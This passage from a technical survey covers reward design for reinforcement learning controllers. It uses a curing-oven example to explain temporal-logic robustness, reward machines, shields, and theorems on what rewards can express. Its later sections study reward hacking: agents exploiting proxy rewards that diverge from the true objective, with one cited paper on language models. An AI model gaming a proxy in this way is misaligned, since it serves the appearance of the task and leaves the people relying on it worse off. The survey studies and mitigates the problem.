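- For a condition at one moment, take the distance to the limit. The robustness of T ≤ 200 is 200 − T, and that of 175 ≤ T ≤ 185 is 5 − |T − 180|.
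- For "always", take the minimum over the period.
- For "eventually", take the maximum over the period.
- For "and", take the smaller of the two values.

Suppose the oven overshoots to 195 °C while warming up, then strays at most 3 degrees from 180 °C during the hold. Its margin on the 200 °C limit is 200 − 195 = 5, and its margin on the hold is 5 − 3 = 2. The robustness of both requirements together is the smaller margin, 2.

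This minimum does not reflect improvements in margins other than the smallest. If the agent learns to cut the peak from 195 to 186 °C, the first margin rises from 5 to 14, but the combined score stays at 2. The peak could also climb to 198 °C without lowering the score.

The score also depends on units. Suppose the engineers add an energy limit of 14 kWh per batch, and this run uses 12. The energy margin is 2 in kilowatt-hours, 2,000 in watt-hours and 0.002 in megawatt-hours. Energy has no effect on the combined score when measured in watt-hours, but it alone determines the score when measured in megawatt-hours. The run satisfies the formula in all three cases, but training would push the agent in different directions. Choosing units thus has much the same effect as choosing weights in a weighted sum.

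Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, trained robots on scores of this kind. Their truncated linear temporal logic applies to finite runs of any length and, unlike signal temporal logic, does not require a time limit on each operator. In simulation, a three-jointed arm had to visit three goals in a set order while avoiding obstacles. They compared robustness with two hand-written rewards, one giving fixed points for right and wrong visits and one based on distances, with weights chosen by a grid search. The arm did considerably better when trained on robustness, and it learned nothing useful from the fixed points. On an easier task with one goal, the tuned distance reward worked about as well as robustness. They judged all three policies by their robustness, which favours the one trained on it.

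The team then trained a real Baxter robot to put bread in a toaster. The formula required the robot never to hit the table or toaster, to reach the slot eventually, to keep the gripper closed until then and to keep it open afterwards. After 80 updates, each using ten runs of about six seconds, the robot succeeded in all 10 trials. With a hand-written reward, it never learned when to open the gripper. The team had tuned that reward's weights by hand because an exhaustive search on a physical robot was infeasible, so better weights may exist.

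Li and colleagues see the minimum as partly an advantage because it focuses learning on whichever requirement is currently the bottleneck. But they acknowledge that a requirement on a different scale can absorb all the agent's effort, so they rescaled the gripper's margins by hand.

A policy can also have high average robustness without reliably satisfying the specification. If one oven policy has a margin of 1 in every batch and another has a margin of 4 in 70% of batches and −1 in the rest, the second has the higher average (2.5 against 1) but violates the specification in 30% of batches. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, therefore maximise the probability of satisfying the formula and use average robustness only as a secondary measure.

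Another drawback of robustness as a reward is that it depends on the whole run, so in Li and colleagues' method the agent receives it only at the end. Some later methods add the recent history to the state, but the oven's first formula spans 30 minutes, or 1,800 temperatures at one reading per second. An automaton can store the relevant part of that history in far less space.

### Reward machines

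A reward machine is a finite-state automaton that tracks progress through a task and issues the rewards. It has a set of states, a starting state, a rule that moves it between states when certain events occur, and a reward for each move. The oven's machine needs four main states and two timers, one for the batch and one for the hold:

| State | Meaning | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Warming | The temperature is outside the band | *Holding* if it enters the band by minute 10, otherwise *Failed* |
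| Holding | The temperature is inside the band and the hold timer is running | *Done* after 20 minutes; if the temperature leaves the band, *Warming* before minute 10 and *Failed* from then on |
| Done | The batch has cured | None |
| Failed | The batch has broken a rule | None |

The machine also moves from *Warming* or *Holding* to *Failed* if the temperature exceeds 200 °C or the heater runs while the door is open. The move to *Done* earns 1 point and all others earn 0.

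In the run that peaked at 195 °C, the oven passes 178 °C at minute 6 on its way up, so the machine enters *Holding*. At minute 7 the oven is at 195 °C, so the machine returns to *Warming*. At minute 9 the oven has cooled to 183 °C, so the machine re-enters *Holding* and the hold timer restarts from zero. At minute 29 the machine reaches *Done* and gives 1 point. Without the move back to *Warming*, the machine would have failed a batch that the formula allows.

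With one-minute steps, the two timers take only a limited number of values. Each combination of main state and timer values can count as a separate state, so the automaton is finite.

To make the reward Markovian, engineers add the machine's state u, including its timers, to the plant state s that the agent observes. After each step,

u′ = δ_u(u, events) and r = δ_r(u, u′)

where δ_u is the rule for moving between states and δ_r gives the reward for each move. The timers in u tell the agent how close the batch is to earning its point. The plant determines s′ and the machine's rule then determines u′, so the pair (s, u) contains everything about the task's history that affects future rewards. Standard learning algorithms can then handle the task.

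Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) point out in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* that the rewards look random to an agent that cannot observe u. The machine supplies memory only about the task, so if heat stored in the oven's walls affects the next temperature, the engineers still have to measure or estimate that heat.

Without discounting, the oven's return is 1 for a batch that satisfies all the rules and 0 otherwise, so the expected return is the probability of satisfying them. Like the completion bonus, this reward is very sparse. Olivieri and colleagues treat sparsity as a central difficulty of rewards based on logic. They address it partly with hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed run as a success at whatever goal it reached.

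Rewards for intermediate stages also help, but they can create new faults. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) describes a cart that had to balance a pole while moving to region A and then to region B. A reward machine gave 1 point per step at first, 2 after the cart had reached A, and 10 while it was in B. Some policies settled near A and collected 2 points per step. The team added a second machine that ended the episode when a formula detected that the cart had stayed on the left side for 300 steps, starting at some point between steps 100 and 200. Over ten training runs, all policies then reached a total reward of around 3,000, whereas some had previously stalled at around 800. The designers had to recognise the bad behaviour before they could write a formula for it.

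The same team tested agents on a task in which they had to fetch a key and then open a door. On a 12-by-12 grid, agents with the reward machine needed 27 steps on average, compared with 926 for agents trained on the environment's original reward. On a 7-by-7 grid, the two groups did equally well.

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues drew their machines by hand and used signal temporal logic to detect the events that trigger transitions, whereas Bozkurt and colleagues generate the whole machine from a formula. Their automaton can follow several branches of a formula at once, each with its own clock, and the agent observes the active branches and their clock values. They prove that any policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. The proof does not guarantee that training will find such a policy, and for some formulas about endless behaviour no algorithm can guarantee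 this. In simulations, the method achieved higher satisfaction rates and robustness than training on robustness directly.

Ordinary reward machines also cannot count without limit or store arbitrary values. A finite machine can enforce "clean the oven after every 50 batches" with 50 states, but it cannot enforce "unload exactly as many parts as were loaded" if the load can be any size. Donnelly and colleagues remove this limit with monitors that store variables, though the resulting machine may have infinitely many states.

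Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, also give monitors memory, but use it to give the agent a graded reward at every step. As a run proceeds, the monitors update the minimum or maximum of each condition's value, which lies between 0 and 1. This range reduces the problem with units, though engineers still choose how to scale each condition. Breaking a safety formula cancels all later rewards, or replaces them with a fixed penalty, so good performance afterwards cannot make up for the violation.

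They tested the monitors on 12 standard simulated tasks, using a measure of task completion hidden from the agents. Graded monitors beat true-or-false monitors on 11 of the 12, by a wide margin on some tasks and by less than one percentage point on others. But the handcrafted rewards supplied with the tasks did best on nine. Some of these rewards used information unavailable to the monitors, which made the comparison somewhat uneven. Even so, the results give no reason to expect a formula to outperform a well-designed reward on a familiar task.

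### A goal language for industrial users

Most process engineers do not write temporal logic. Zhao and Campos (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks*, designed a simpler notation for them as part of Inkling, the programming language of Microsoft's Bonsai platform for training industrial controllers. It has five types of goal:

| Goal | Meaning | Oven example |
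|---|---|---|
| Reach | Get into a range as quickly as possible | Temperature above 175 °C |
| Drive | Get into a range quickly and stay there as much as possible | Temperature between 175 and 185 °C |
| Avoid | Keep out of a range | Temperature above 200 °C |
| Minimize | Push a value as low as possible | Energy below 14 kWh, and lower if possible |
| Maximize | Push a value as high as possible | Parts cured per day |

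The software translates each goal into an extended version of Li and colleagues' logic and converts the formula into an automaton. At every step, the reward is the robustness of the condition that would move the automaton forward. Earlier automata of this type ended the run as soon as the agent met its goal. The Inkling version can continue, so an agent that has brought energy use below 14 kWh still earns more reward by lowering it further. This can express the goal "use little energy", which has no true-or-false formula.

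Zhao and Campos found that the raw scores needed several corrections:

- They divide each variable's robustness by the range of values observed in sampled data, so that different units become comparable.
- They make the reward rise twice as steeply inside the target range as outside it.
- They cap the reward for each step, usually between −2 and 2, so that the agent does not end runs early to escape a very large penalty.
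- When a run ends early, they add or subtract the cap multiplied by the number of remaining steps.

The last correction prevents the agent from gaining by failing early to avoid further penalties. If a 30-step run fails at step 10, the agent loses 2 × 20 = 40 points, the most it could have lost by continuing. Success at step 10 likewise earns 40 points, the most it could have earned by continuing, so the agent gains nothing by delaying success.

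The tests covered balancing a ball on a plate, filling a tank, factory logistics, a chemical reactor and a drone. The ball-balancing agent learned to keep the ball within 5 mm of the centre of a plate 112.5 mm in radius. The reactor agent had to bring a concentration within 0.25 of its target, and it kept improving until it was within 0.08. These results show that the generated rewards can train useful policies on several kinds of problem. The tests did not compare them with hand-written rewards, so they do not show whether the generated ones were better.

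The notation is simple partly because it omits a lot. "Drive" does not include the oven's ten-minute deadline or the length of the hold. Operators for combining goals, such as "then" and "until", were planned only for future versions. The progress measure for "avoid" is the fraction of the maximum run length that the agent spends outside the forbidden range. An oven that overheats in the last minute of a 30-minute run would score 97%, although a separate success measure would record the failure.

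### Shields

Like penalties, rewards based on logic influence what the agent learns to prefer but do not prevent violations. Enforcing a hard constraint requires a mechanism that works regardless of what the agent has learned.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes such a mechanism from a safety automaton and a simplified model of the plant. The automaton tracks whether a run has broken a rule. The rule must be a safety property, meaning that a finite part of the run is enough to reveal any violation, as with "the tank never falls below 1 litre" or "once a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". The model must include everything the real plant can do, but may also include things it cannot.

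To build the shield, an algorithm treats control as a game between the controller and the plant. At each turn the controller picks an action, and the plant responds in the worst way the model allows. The algorithm finds all states from which the controller can keep the plant safe forever, and the shield permits only actions that keep the plant within this set.

For the oven, suppose the model has one-minute steps and two rules:

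- A minute of heating raises the temperature by at most 10 degrees.
- In the first minute after the heater goes off, stored heat raises the temperature by at most another 5 degrees. After that it does not rise.

The calculation works backwards from the limit. First it removes every state above 200 °C. Then it removes states above 195 °C in which the heater has just been on, because stored heat could push the oven over 200 °C even if the controller switches the heater off immediately. A check of the remaining states finds no more to remove, so the calculation stops. Heating for another minute must leave the oven at 195 °C or below, so the shield permits heating only when the oven is at 185 °C or below.

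A simpler check of only the next step would permit heating at 190 °C, since 190 + 10 does not exceed 200. One minute later the oven could be at 200 °C with hot elements, and no action could then keep it within the limit.

Engineers can install a shield before or after the policy. A shield placed before the policy gives it a list of safe actions and works as an action mask. One placed after the policy checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. In both cases the safety guarantee applies during training as well as in use, and does not depend on the learning algorithm. Alshiekh and colleagues also require the shield to interfere only with actions that could endanger safety under the model.

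The action a shield substitutes for a rejected one also affects performance. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, observe that existing shields commonly substitute a random safe action or use a fixed fallback controller, neither of which accounts for later performance. Their shield simulates safe alternatives and uses the predictions to choose among them. In small grid worlds, even a short look-ahead could be enough to find the best path.

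Even with a shield, the agent needs a reward for curing parts, because an oven that never switches on satisfies both safety rules.

The shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. If a new heating element can raise the temperature by 14 degrees a minute, the shield will still permit heating at 185 °C. The oven could then reach 199 °C, and stored heat could take it to 204 °C. If the engineers instead assumed a rise of up to 25 degrees a minute, the shield would be too cautious. It would block heating above 170 °C, so the oven would have to cool out of its 175–185 °C band before it could reheat, and might never complete a hold.

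Probabilistic shields allow a small, chosen risk instead of assuming the worst case. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that automatically generates a model of a grid world, calculates the risk of every action in every state and masks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold, such as 1% or 0.1%. The software can generate this model because the rules of a simulated grid are already available as code, but a factory rarely has such an exact description of its equipment.

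Other researchers learn the model from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a shield on a range of models consistent with sampled transitions, and guarantees at a chosen confidence level that the range contains the true model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield as the agent explores. In most of its test environments, this shield allowed about as many violations as a shield built from the true model. *ProSh* (2025) needs no explicit model, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned estimate of future risk, and its theory covers only deterministic environments. These methods make shields usable where no model exists, but they assume that the data is representative instead of assuming that a given model of the plant is correct. If the samples never include a full oven with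 a new heating element, the learned model may be wrong for that case.

### New formulas and coarse formulas

A factory that changes its recipes would like a controller to follow a new formula without retraining. Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, tested how well five existing methods do this. Their benchmark has 19 variants of simulated environments in which robots must visit some regions and avoid others in a specified order. In one environment with coloured zones, the results for familiar types of formula and for new ones were:

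| Method | Success, familiar | Success, new | Safety violations, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 58% | 4% | 40% |
| GCRL-LTL | 85% | 63% | 11% |
| RAD-embeddings | 92% | 69% | 15% |
| DeepLTL | 84% | 71% | 13% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 96% | 1% |

The success rates of the first four methods fell by 13 to 54 percentage points. GenZ-LTL, which comes from Guo's own group, gives the policy only the current subgoal and treats safety as a hard constraint. The policy then handles a new formula as a series of familiar short tasks.

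Tasks without an end were harder. When a robot had to respond to events indefinitely in the coloured zones, GCRL-LTL violated the safety rules in 44% of runs, DeepLTL in 32% and GenZ-LTL in 5%. A continuously running plant is more like these tasks than the short ones, and even 5% would be far too high for a hard constraint. Several methods also succeeded less often as the sequences of subgoals grew longer. Guo and colleagues describe their environments as relatively abstract, so the figures are better evidence of how the methods compare than of how often they would fail in a factory.

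A formula can also be correct but too coarse to learn from. "Reach the band by minute 10" is satisfied by any arrival in time, even if the heating elements are so hot that the oven will then overshoot. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, 2026) lists such coarse formulas among the main practical limits of the approach, along with the computation needed to enforce safety at scale.

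Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present a program called AutoSpec that repairs some of these formulas. It represents the task as a graph whose edges are small subtasks, each requiring the agent to reach one region while staying inside another. When the agent fails too often on an edge, AutoSpec examines its recorded runs and tries four changes in turn:

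1. Shrink the target region to the part that successful runs reached, or remove areas where runs failed from the permitted region.
2. Add a waypoint halfway along successful runs.
3. Restrict the starting region to states from which runs succeeded.
4. Add a route through another part of the graph.

For the oven, the first change might narrow "reach the band" to "reach the band with the elements below a certain temperature", if the state includes the element temperature. The second might add a waypoint at 150 °C.

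In tests on simulated rooms, removing a trap from the target region raised the success rate from 15% to 85%, and adding a waypoint raised it from 20% to 90%. In randomly generated environments with 100 rooms, AutoSpec increased success from about 20% to 60%, while the average computing time rose from about 240 to 390 seconds. But AutoSpec needs some successful runs to learn from. When it was paired with a learning algorithm that spread its exploration across all the subtasks at once, it could not refine several subtasks because they produced no successes.

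Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run satisfying the refined formula also satisfies the original, but some acceptable runs may violate the refined formula. They also assume that the original formula is correct. If the engineers forgot the door rule, a policy could satisfy every refined version and still heat the oven with the door open.

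## What theorems say about rewards as stand-ins for specifications

Theorems cover both ways a reward can fall short of a specification. There may be no reward whose best policies are exactly the acceptable ones, or one may exist but the engineers use only an approximation of it. Nearly all of these theorems assume a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, so they describe an idealised plant more closely than a real one controlled by a neural network.

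### Requirements that no Markov reward can express

A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways of stating a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of runs. For each, it proves that some tasks have no matching Markov reward.

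One of their counterexamples translates easily to a factory. Suppose a machine alternates between parts for two customers and can mark them with a round or a square stamp. The factory doesn't mind which customer gets which stamp, as long as the two differ. There are four fixed policies, and two of them are acceptable: round for the first customer and square for the second, or the reverse. The stamp does not affect which part comes next, so a policy's return is the sum of what it earns on each customer's parts. Writing V(first stamp, second stamp) for the return,

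V(round, square) + V(square, round) = V(round, round) + V(square, square)

because both sides contain the same four amounts. If both acceptable policies earned more than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. No Markov reward can therefore separate them.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general condition for a set of policies to be exactly the optimal policies for some Markov reward. Each state must have a list of permitted actions, and the set must contain every policy that follows those lists and no others. "Always move in the same direction" does not meet this condition. North and east would both have to be permitted in every state, so a robot that zigzags between them would also be optimal.

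Adding memory to the state solves the stamp problem. If the state includes the stamp last used for the other customer, the rule becomes "use the other one", which a Markov reward can express. Timers and reward machines add memory in the same way. Another remedy is to keep several reward totals instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that a reward with several components can characterise every set of fixed policies, apart from degenerate cases. For the stamps, it is enough to require that at most half of the marks are round and at most half are square, although a policy that picks stamps at random would also meet these limits on average.

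Engineers can test whether a suitable reward exists. The return of a policy π is

J(π) = Σ R(s, a)·F_π(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F_π(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to do so. Each demand that one policy should earn more than another is then a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Abel and colleagues' algorithm solves these inequalities and either returns a reward or reports that none exists. It needs to know the plant's transition probabilities, which limits its use outside small models. When Abel and colleagues applied it to random sets of policies in environments with a handful of states, some sets had no matching reward under nearly every setting they tried. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. Two ovens with the same specification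 may therefore need different rewards.

### "Eventually" and discounted rewards

A translation from a formula to a reward preserves optimality if every policy with the highest return also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. The plant's transition probabilities are not known in advance, so the translation must work whatever they are. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that no translation into discounted rewards can meet this requirement for "eventually" or "always", which set no time limit, even if the reward may depend on the whole history of the run.

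Suppose a plant must eventually clear a blocked filter and has two ways to do it. A strong flush works at once with probability 0.95 and otherwise bursts the filter for good. A gentle soak has a 1% chance of working each hour and does no damage. The soak is certain to succeed in the end, so it is the better policy under the formula. If clearing the filter earns 1 point, the flush has a return of 0.95. With a discount factor of γ per hour and a success probability of p per hour, the soak's return is

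p / (1 − γ·(1 − p))

With p = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the soak's return is about 0.50, so training favours the flush. Raising γ to 0.9999 lifts the return to 0.99, and training favours the soak. But if the soak's chance of working is only 0.01% per hour, its return falls back to 0.50, even with the higher γ. For any discount factor below 1, training will wrongly favour the flush if the soak is slow enough.

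The proof extends this idea to all discounted rewards. In a plant where the flush always works and the soak never does, a correct reward must give the flush a higher return by some margin. Discounting makes the distant future negligible, so the first few hours determine most of that margin. If the flush instead fails very rarely and the soak works very slowly, the early hours are almost the same, so the flush still has the higher return even though the soak is now the better policy.

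Several published translations preserve optimality once the discount factor is close enough to 1. Alur and colleagues point out that how close it must be depends on the transition probabilities, which are unknown. An engineer who knows roughly how long the plant's slowest relevant process takes can still choose a safe value. In the filter example, though, the problem may be the formula rather than the reward. The slower soak takes 10,000 hours on average, and few plant managers would wait more than a year to avoid a 5% risk of bursting a filter.

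### Why finite data cannot settle an open-ended requirement

A learner could avoid discounting by estimating the probability of satisfying the formula directly. Such a learner is "probably approximately correct" if it returns a nearly optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of samples that depends only on the size of the problem and the accuracy wanted. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves when this guarantee is possible for formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), which counts time in steps. It is possible if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies the formula.

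The proof uses two plants that look alike because their filter-cleaning fluids, X and Y, usually do nothing. In the first plant, each use of X has a small probability p of clearing the filter, and each use of Y has the same probability of destroying it. In the second plant, the effects are reversed. With unlimited use, the right fluid is certain to clear the filter eventually, and the wrong one is certain to destroy it.

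Until the agent has seen a filter clear or break, its data are the same in both plants and it can only guess. The chance of seeing neither event in N trials is at least (1 − p)^N, and in one of the two plants the guess will be wrong at least half the time. Keeping the total risk below δ therefore requires

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this comes to 161 trials if p is 1%, about 1,600 if p is 0.1%, and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p could be even smaller, no number of trials is enough for every plant. When Yang and colleagues tested existing algorithms, the number of samples needed rose steeply as p fell from 10% to 0.1%.

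A guarantee becomes possible again if the engineers know a lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. This is unrealistic for many safety requirements, because the relevant faults are rare and their exact probabilities are unknown.

### Long-run average reward

Replacing the discounted sum with a long-run average removes the penalty for slowness. Suppose the plant earns 1 point for every hour the filter is clear, and the return is the average per hour over unlimited time. The soak then has an expected return of 1 and the flush 0.95, however long the soak takes. Alur and colleagues proved that small reward machines of this kind preserve optimality for "eventually" and "always", but left open whether the same was possible for all of linear temporal logic.

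*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reward can stand in for a specification, provided the reward has memory. Its example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. Without memory, a car that visits once and then drives on forever earns the same long-run average reward as a car that never visits, because a single visit doesn't change an average over infinitely many steps. A reward machine that counts visits can give 1 point per step after the first visit, and nothing before the first visit or after a second.

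In the general construction, the machine records every transition seen so far and uses this record to find regions of the state space where the plant could stay forever while satisfying the formula. It gives a reward of 1 per step as long as the run is in such a region and always takes the same chosen action in each state. The record may be incomplete at first, but a run that stays in a region will almost certainly reveal all the transitions that matter there. Policies with a nearly maximal average reward also have a nearly maximal probability of satisfying the formula.

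The result comes with several conditions:

- The plant must have finitely many states and actions, and the agent must observe the state fully.
- The reward machine can be exponentially large. It shrinks to the size of the formula's own automaton if the engineers know which transitions are possible, even without their probabilities.
- Learning succeeds only in the limit. The algorithm solves a series of discounted problems with discount factors of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, each more accurately than the last. From some point on, its policies are optimal, but nobody can tell when it has reached that point.

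The last condition makes the result compatible with Yang and colleagues' theorem, because endless learning can produce an optimal policy even though no finite amount of data guarantees one.

### Requirements with deadlines

Most requirements for a plant have a time limit, and rewards work much better for these. For example, 30 minutes are always enough to decide whether a batch satisfied the oven's curing formula. With timers in the state, the engineers can give 1 point at minute 30 for a successful batch and 0 otherwise. Discounting multiplies the reward for every success by the same factor, γ^30, so the policy with the highest return is also the most reliable one. The point has to come at a fixed time because, if the agent received it as soon as the cure was complete, a faster but slightly less reliable policy could earn more.

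| Requirement | Always decided by a fixed time? | Discounted reward that is right whatever the plant's probabilities? | Guaranteed accuracy from finite data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the cure by minute 30 | Yes | Yes, with timers | Yes |
| Stay below 200 °C for a 30-minute batch | Yes | Yes, with a record of any violation | Yes |
| Stay below 200 °C forever | No | No | No |
| Clear the filter eventually | No | No | No |
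| Answer every alarm within 10 minutes, forever | No | No | No |

The alarm rule contains a deadline but applies indefinitely, so no finite run can show that it will always be met. Engineers can limit the rule to a single shift, which restores the guarantees, but the agent then has no incentive to leave the plant in good condition for the next shift.

Even where the guarantee holds, it ensures only that the policy is close to the best achievable. If no controller could cure more than 80% of batches on time, a policy that fails to cure one batch in five on time would satisfy it. The guarantee also assumes that the samples come from the plant itself or from an exact simulator.

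### When two rewards disagree

In practice, engineers train on a proxy reward that only approximates what they want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of when this could go wrong. Two rewards with returns J_1 and J_2 are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J_1(π) < J_1(π′) and J_2(π) > J_2(π′)

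If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom but none for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that gives points only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. A proxy that ignores differences in value by giving 1 point for every room is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points. It is hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, then scores higher than cleaning the kitchen.

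The robot has only eight policies, one for each combination of rooms. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost no proxies are unhackable when a policy may choose its actions with any probability. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This remains true if the set of policies includes only nearly optimal ones or only nearly deterministic ones.

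The proof uses the formula for J(π) given above, which is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. These frequencies can serve as the coordinates of a policy, so each reward has one direction in which its return rises fastest. If two rewards have different directions, some small step raises one return and lowers the other. When a policy's action probabilities are adjustable, changing them slightly can move the policy in every direction that the plant allows.

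The oven's training reward, the proxy, treats one minute in the temperature band as worth 10 kWh. If the factory's true rate is 5 kWh, any change that uses between 5 and 10 extra kWh to gain a minute raises the proxy return but leaves the factory worse off. At 7 kWh, the proxy return rises by 0.3 while the true return falls by 0.4. A weighted sum with even a slightly wrong weight is therefore hackable wherever the agent can make trades at a rate between the proxy's and the true one.

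A wrong weight is not always dangerous, however. If the proxy valued a minute at 5.26 kWh instead of 5, the rewards would still be hackable, but the factory would lose at most about 0.05 points for each minute gained. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict" and stress that hackability does not mean hacking will happen. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also notes that the definition does not show whether the resulting policy will be beneficial, harmful or catastrophic.

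The result is more encouraging when the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, because there is always an unhackable, non-constant proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem slightly by excluding lists whose visit frequencies all lie on one line. A reward is thus easier to specify safely for an agent that chooses among a few tested recipes than for one that sets heater power freely.

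The 2026 paper also applies the definition to simulators. A simulator is exploitable if one policy earns more than another in simulation but less in the plant. The paper proves that, as with rewards, this is essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies. The reassuring result for finite lists of policies, however, does not hold for simulators. A correct reward in an imperfect simulator can therefore still rank policies wrongly. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which the simulator is safe to use, under a weaker definition that tolerates small errors.

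### Over-optimising a proxy

Optimising a flawed proxy often helps at first and does harm later. Suppose the oven's proxy gives 1 point for each extra part in a batch and 1 point for each minute cut from the warm-up. The true score, which reflects the value to the factory, rises by 2 points for each extra part but falls by half a point for each minute cut, because fast heating warps some parts. If training adds one part for every minute it cuts, each such step raises the true score by 1.5. Once the oven is full, at ten extra parts, training can only shorten the warm-up. The proxy return then keeps rising, while the true score falls from its peak of 15 by half a point for each further minute cut.

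*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) analyses this geometry and derives a rule for stopping early. Given a limit on the angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward, the rule stops training when further progress might lower the true return. It prevented the decline in every test, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. The rule has to allow for the worst true reward within the angle limit, so it often stops when continuing would have been harmless.

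Another approach is to keep the agent close to a policy that people already trust. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) defines hacking relative to such a reference policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs if the proxy's optimal policy has a lower true return than the reference policy. In a plant, the natural reference is the existing controller. This definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues because it counts only outcomes worse than the reference policy's.

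Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the true return improves if training includes a suitable penalty for visiting states and actions at different rates from the reference policy. A common alternative penalises differences in the action probabilities within each state, but this can miss gradual drift. For example, an oven controller that heats slightly more than the old one every minute may reach temperatures the old one never did. In their simulated tests, the penalty on visits gave better true performance in every environment, whereas the penalty on action probabilities was difficult to tune in some of them. Either penalty also limits how far the agent can improve on the reference policy.

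Two later papers build on this work. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of rewards that correlate sufficiently with the true one, so that the policy does not depend on the errors of a single proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that optimising its repaired reward cannot produce a policy worse than the reference policy.

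Engineers can also watch for over-optimisation directly if they keep one measure of performance out of the reward. For the oven, this could be a laboratory test of the cured coating. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats a rise in proxy return while independent performance falls as the warning sign. It adds that an exploit can occur without this sign, because it may be present from the start or may raise the proxy without affecting quality. Subtracting one score from the other is informative only if both use the same scale.

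*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, under general conditions, that the true reward has at most one turning point as the pressure to optimise the proxy increases. If this held for the oven, the right time to stop training would be the first lasting decline in the coating test results. But the proof concerns a family of output distributions that vary with a single setting, whereas training changes a controller in many ways at once.

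### Telling a wrong reward from a badly learned policy

When a trained controller does something unwanted, either the reward favours that behaviour or training failed to find something better. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a teaching tool for reinforcement learning, distinguishes the two causes by computing the best possible policy under the written reward.

The tool uses a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in one corner and earns 10 points for reaching the goal in the opposite corner, eight steps away. Every other step costs 0.1 points and the discount factor is 0.95. Two pits, each four steps from the start, end the run and normally cost 10 points. The best route to the goal has a return of

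0.95^7 × 10 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95^6) ≈ 6.98 − 0.60 = 6.38

Suppose somebody changes the pit's reward to P. Going straight to a pit then returns

0.95^3 × P − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2) ≈ 0.857·P − 0.285

The two returns are equal at P ≈ 7.774. Below this value the goal is optimal, and above it the pit is.

Jueng trained agents with pit rewards of 5 and 20, using ten random seeds for each. All twenty ended up in a pit, but for different reasons:

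| Pit reward | Return from the pit | Return from the goal | Optimal policy | Cause of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | Goal | The agent explored too little |
| 20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | Pit | The reward is wrong |

With a pit reward of 5, the agent keeps falling into the nearby pit, which ends the run before it can find the goal. Better exploration would fix this. With a pit reward of 20, better training would only make the agent reach the pit more consistently. The behaviour looks identical in both cases, and Jueng admits at first mistaking the 5-point case for reward hacking.

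The test can also detect a faulty reward that observing the trained policy would miss. If the computed optimum is unacceptable, the reward is wrong even if the policy behaves well, and a longer training run or a better algorithm may expose the fault.

A reward can make the intended policy optimal and still be poorly suited to learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows this for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly towards higher reward. If a bad output earns more than the policy's current average but less than the best output, the policy can stall near that bad output. The pit worth 5 points is a similar trap, and lowering its reward would help the agent without changing the optimal policy.

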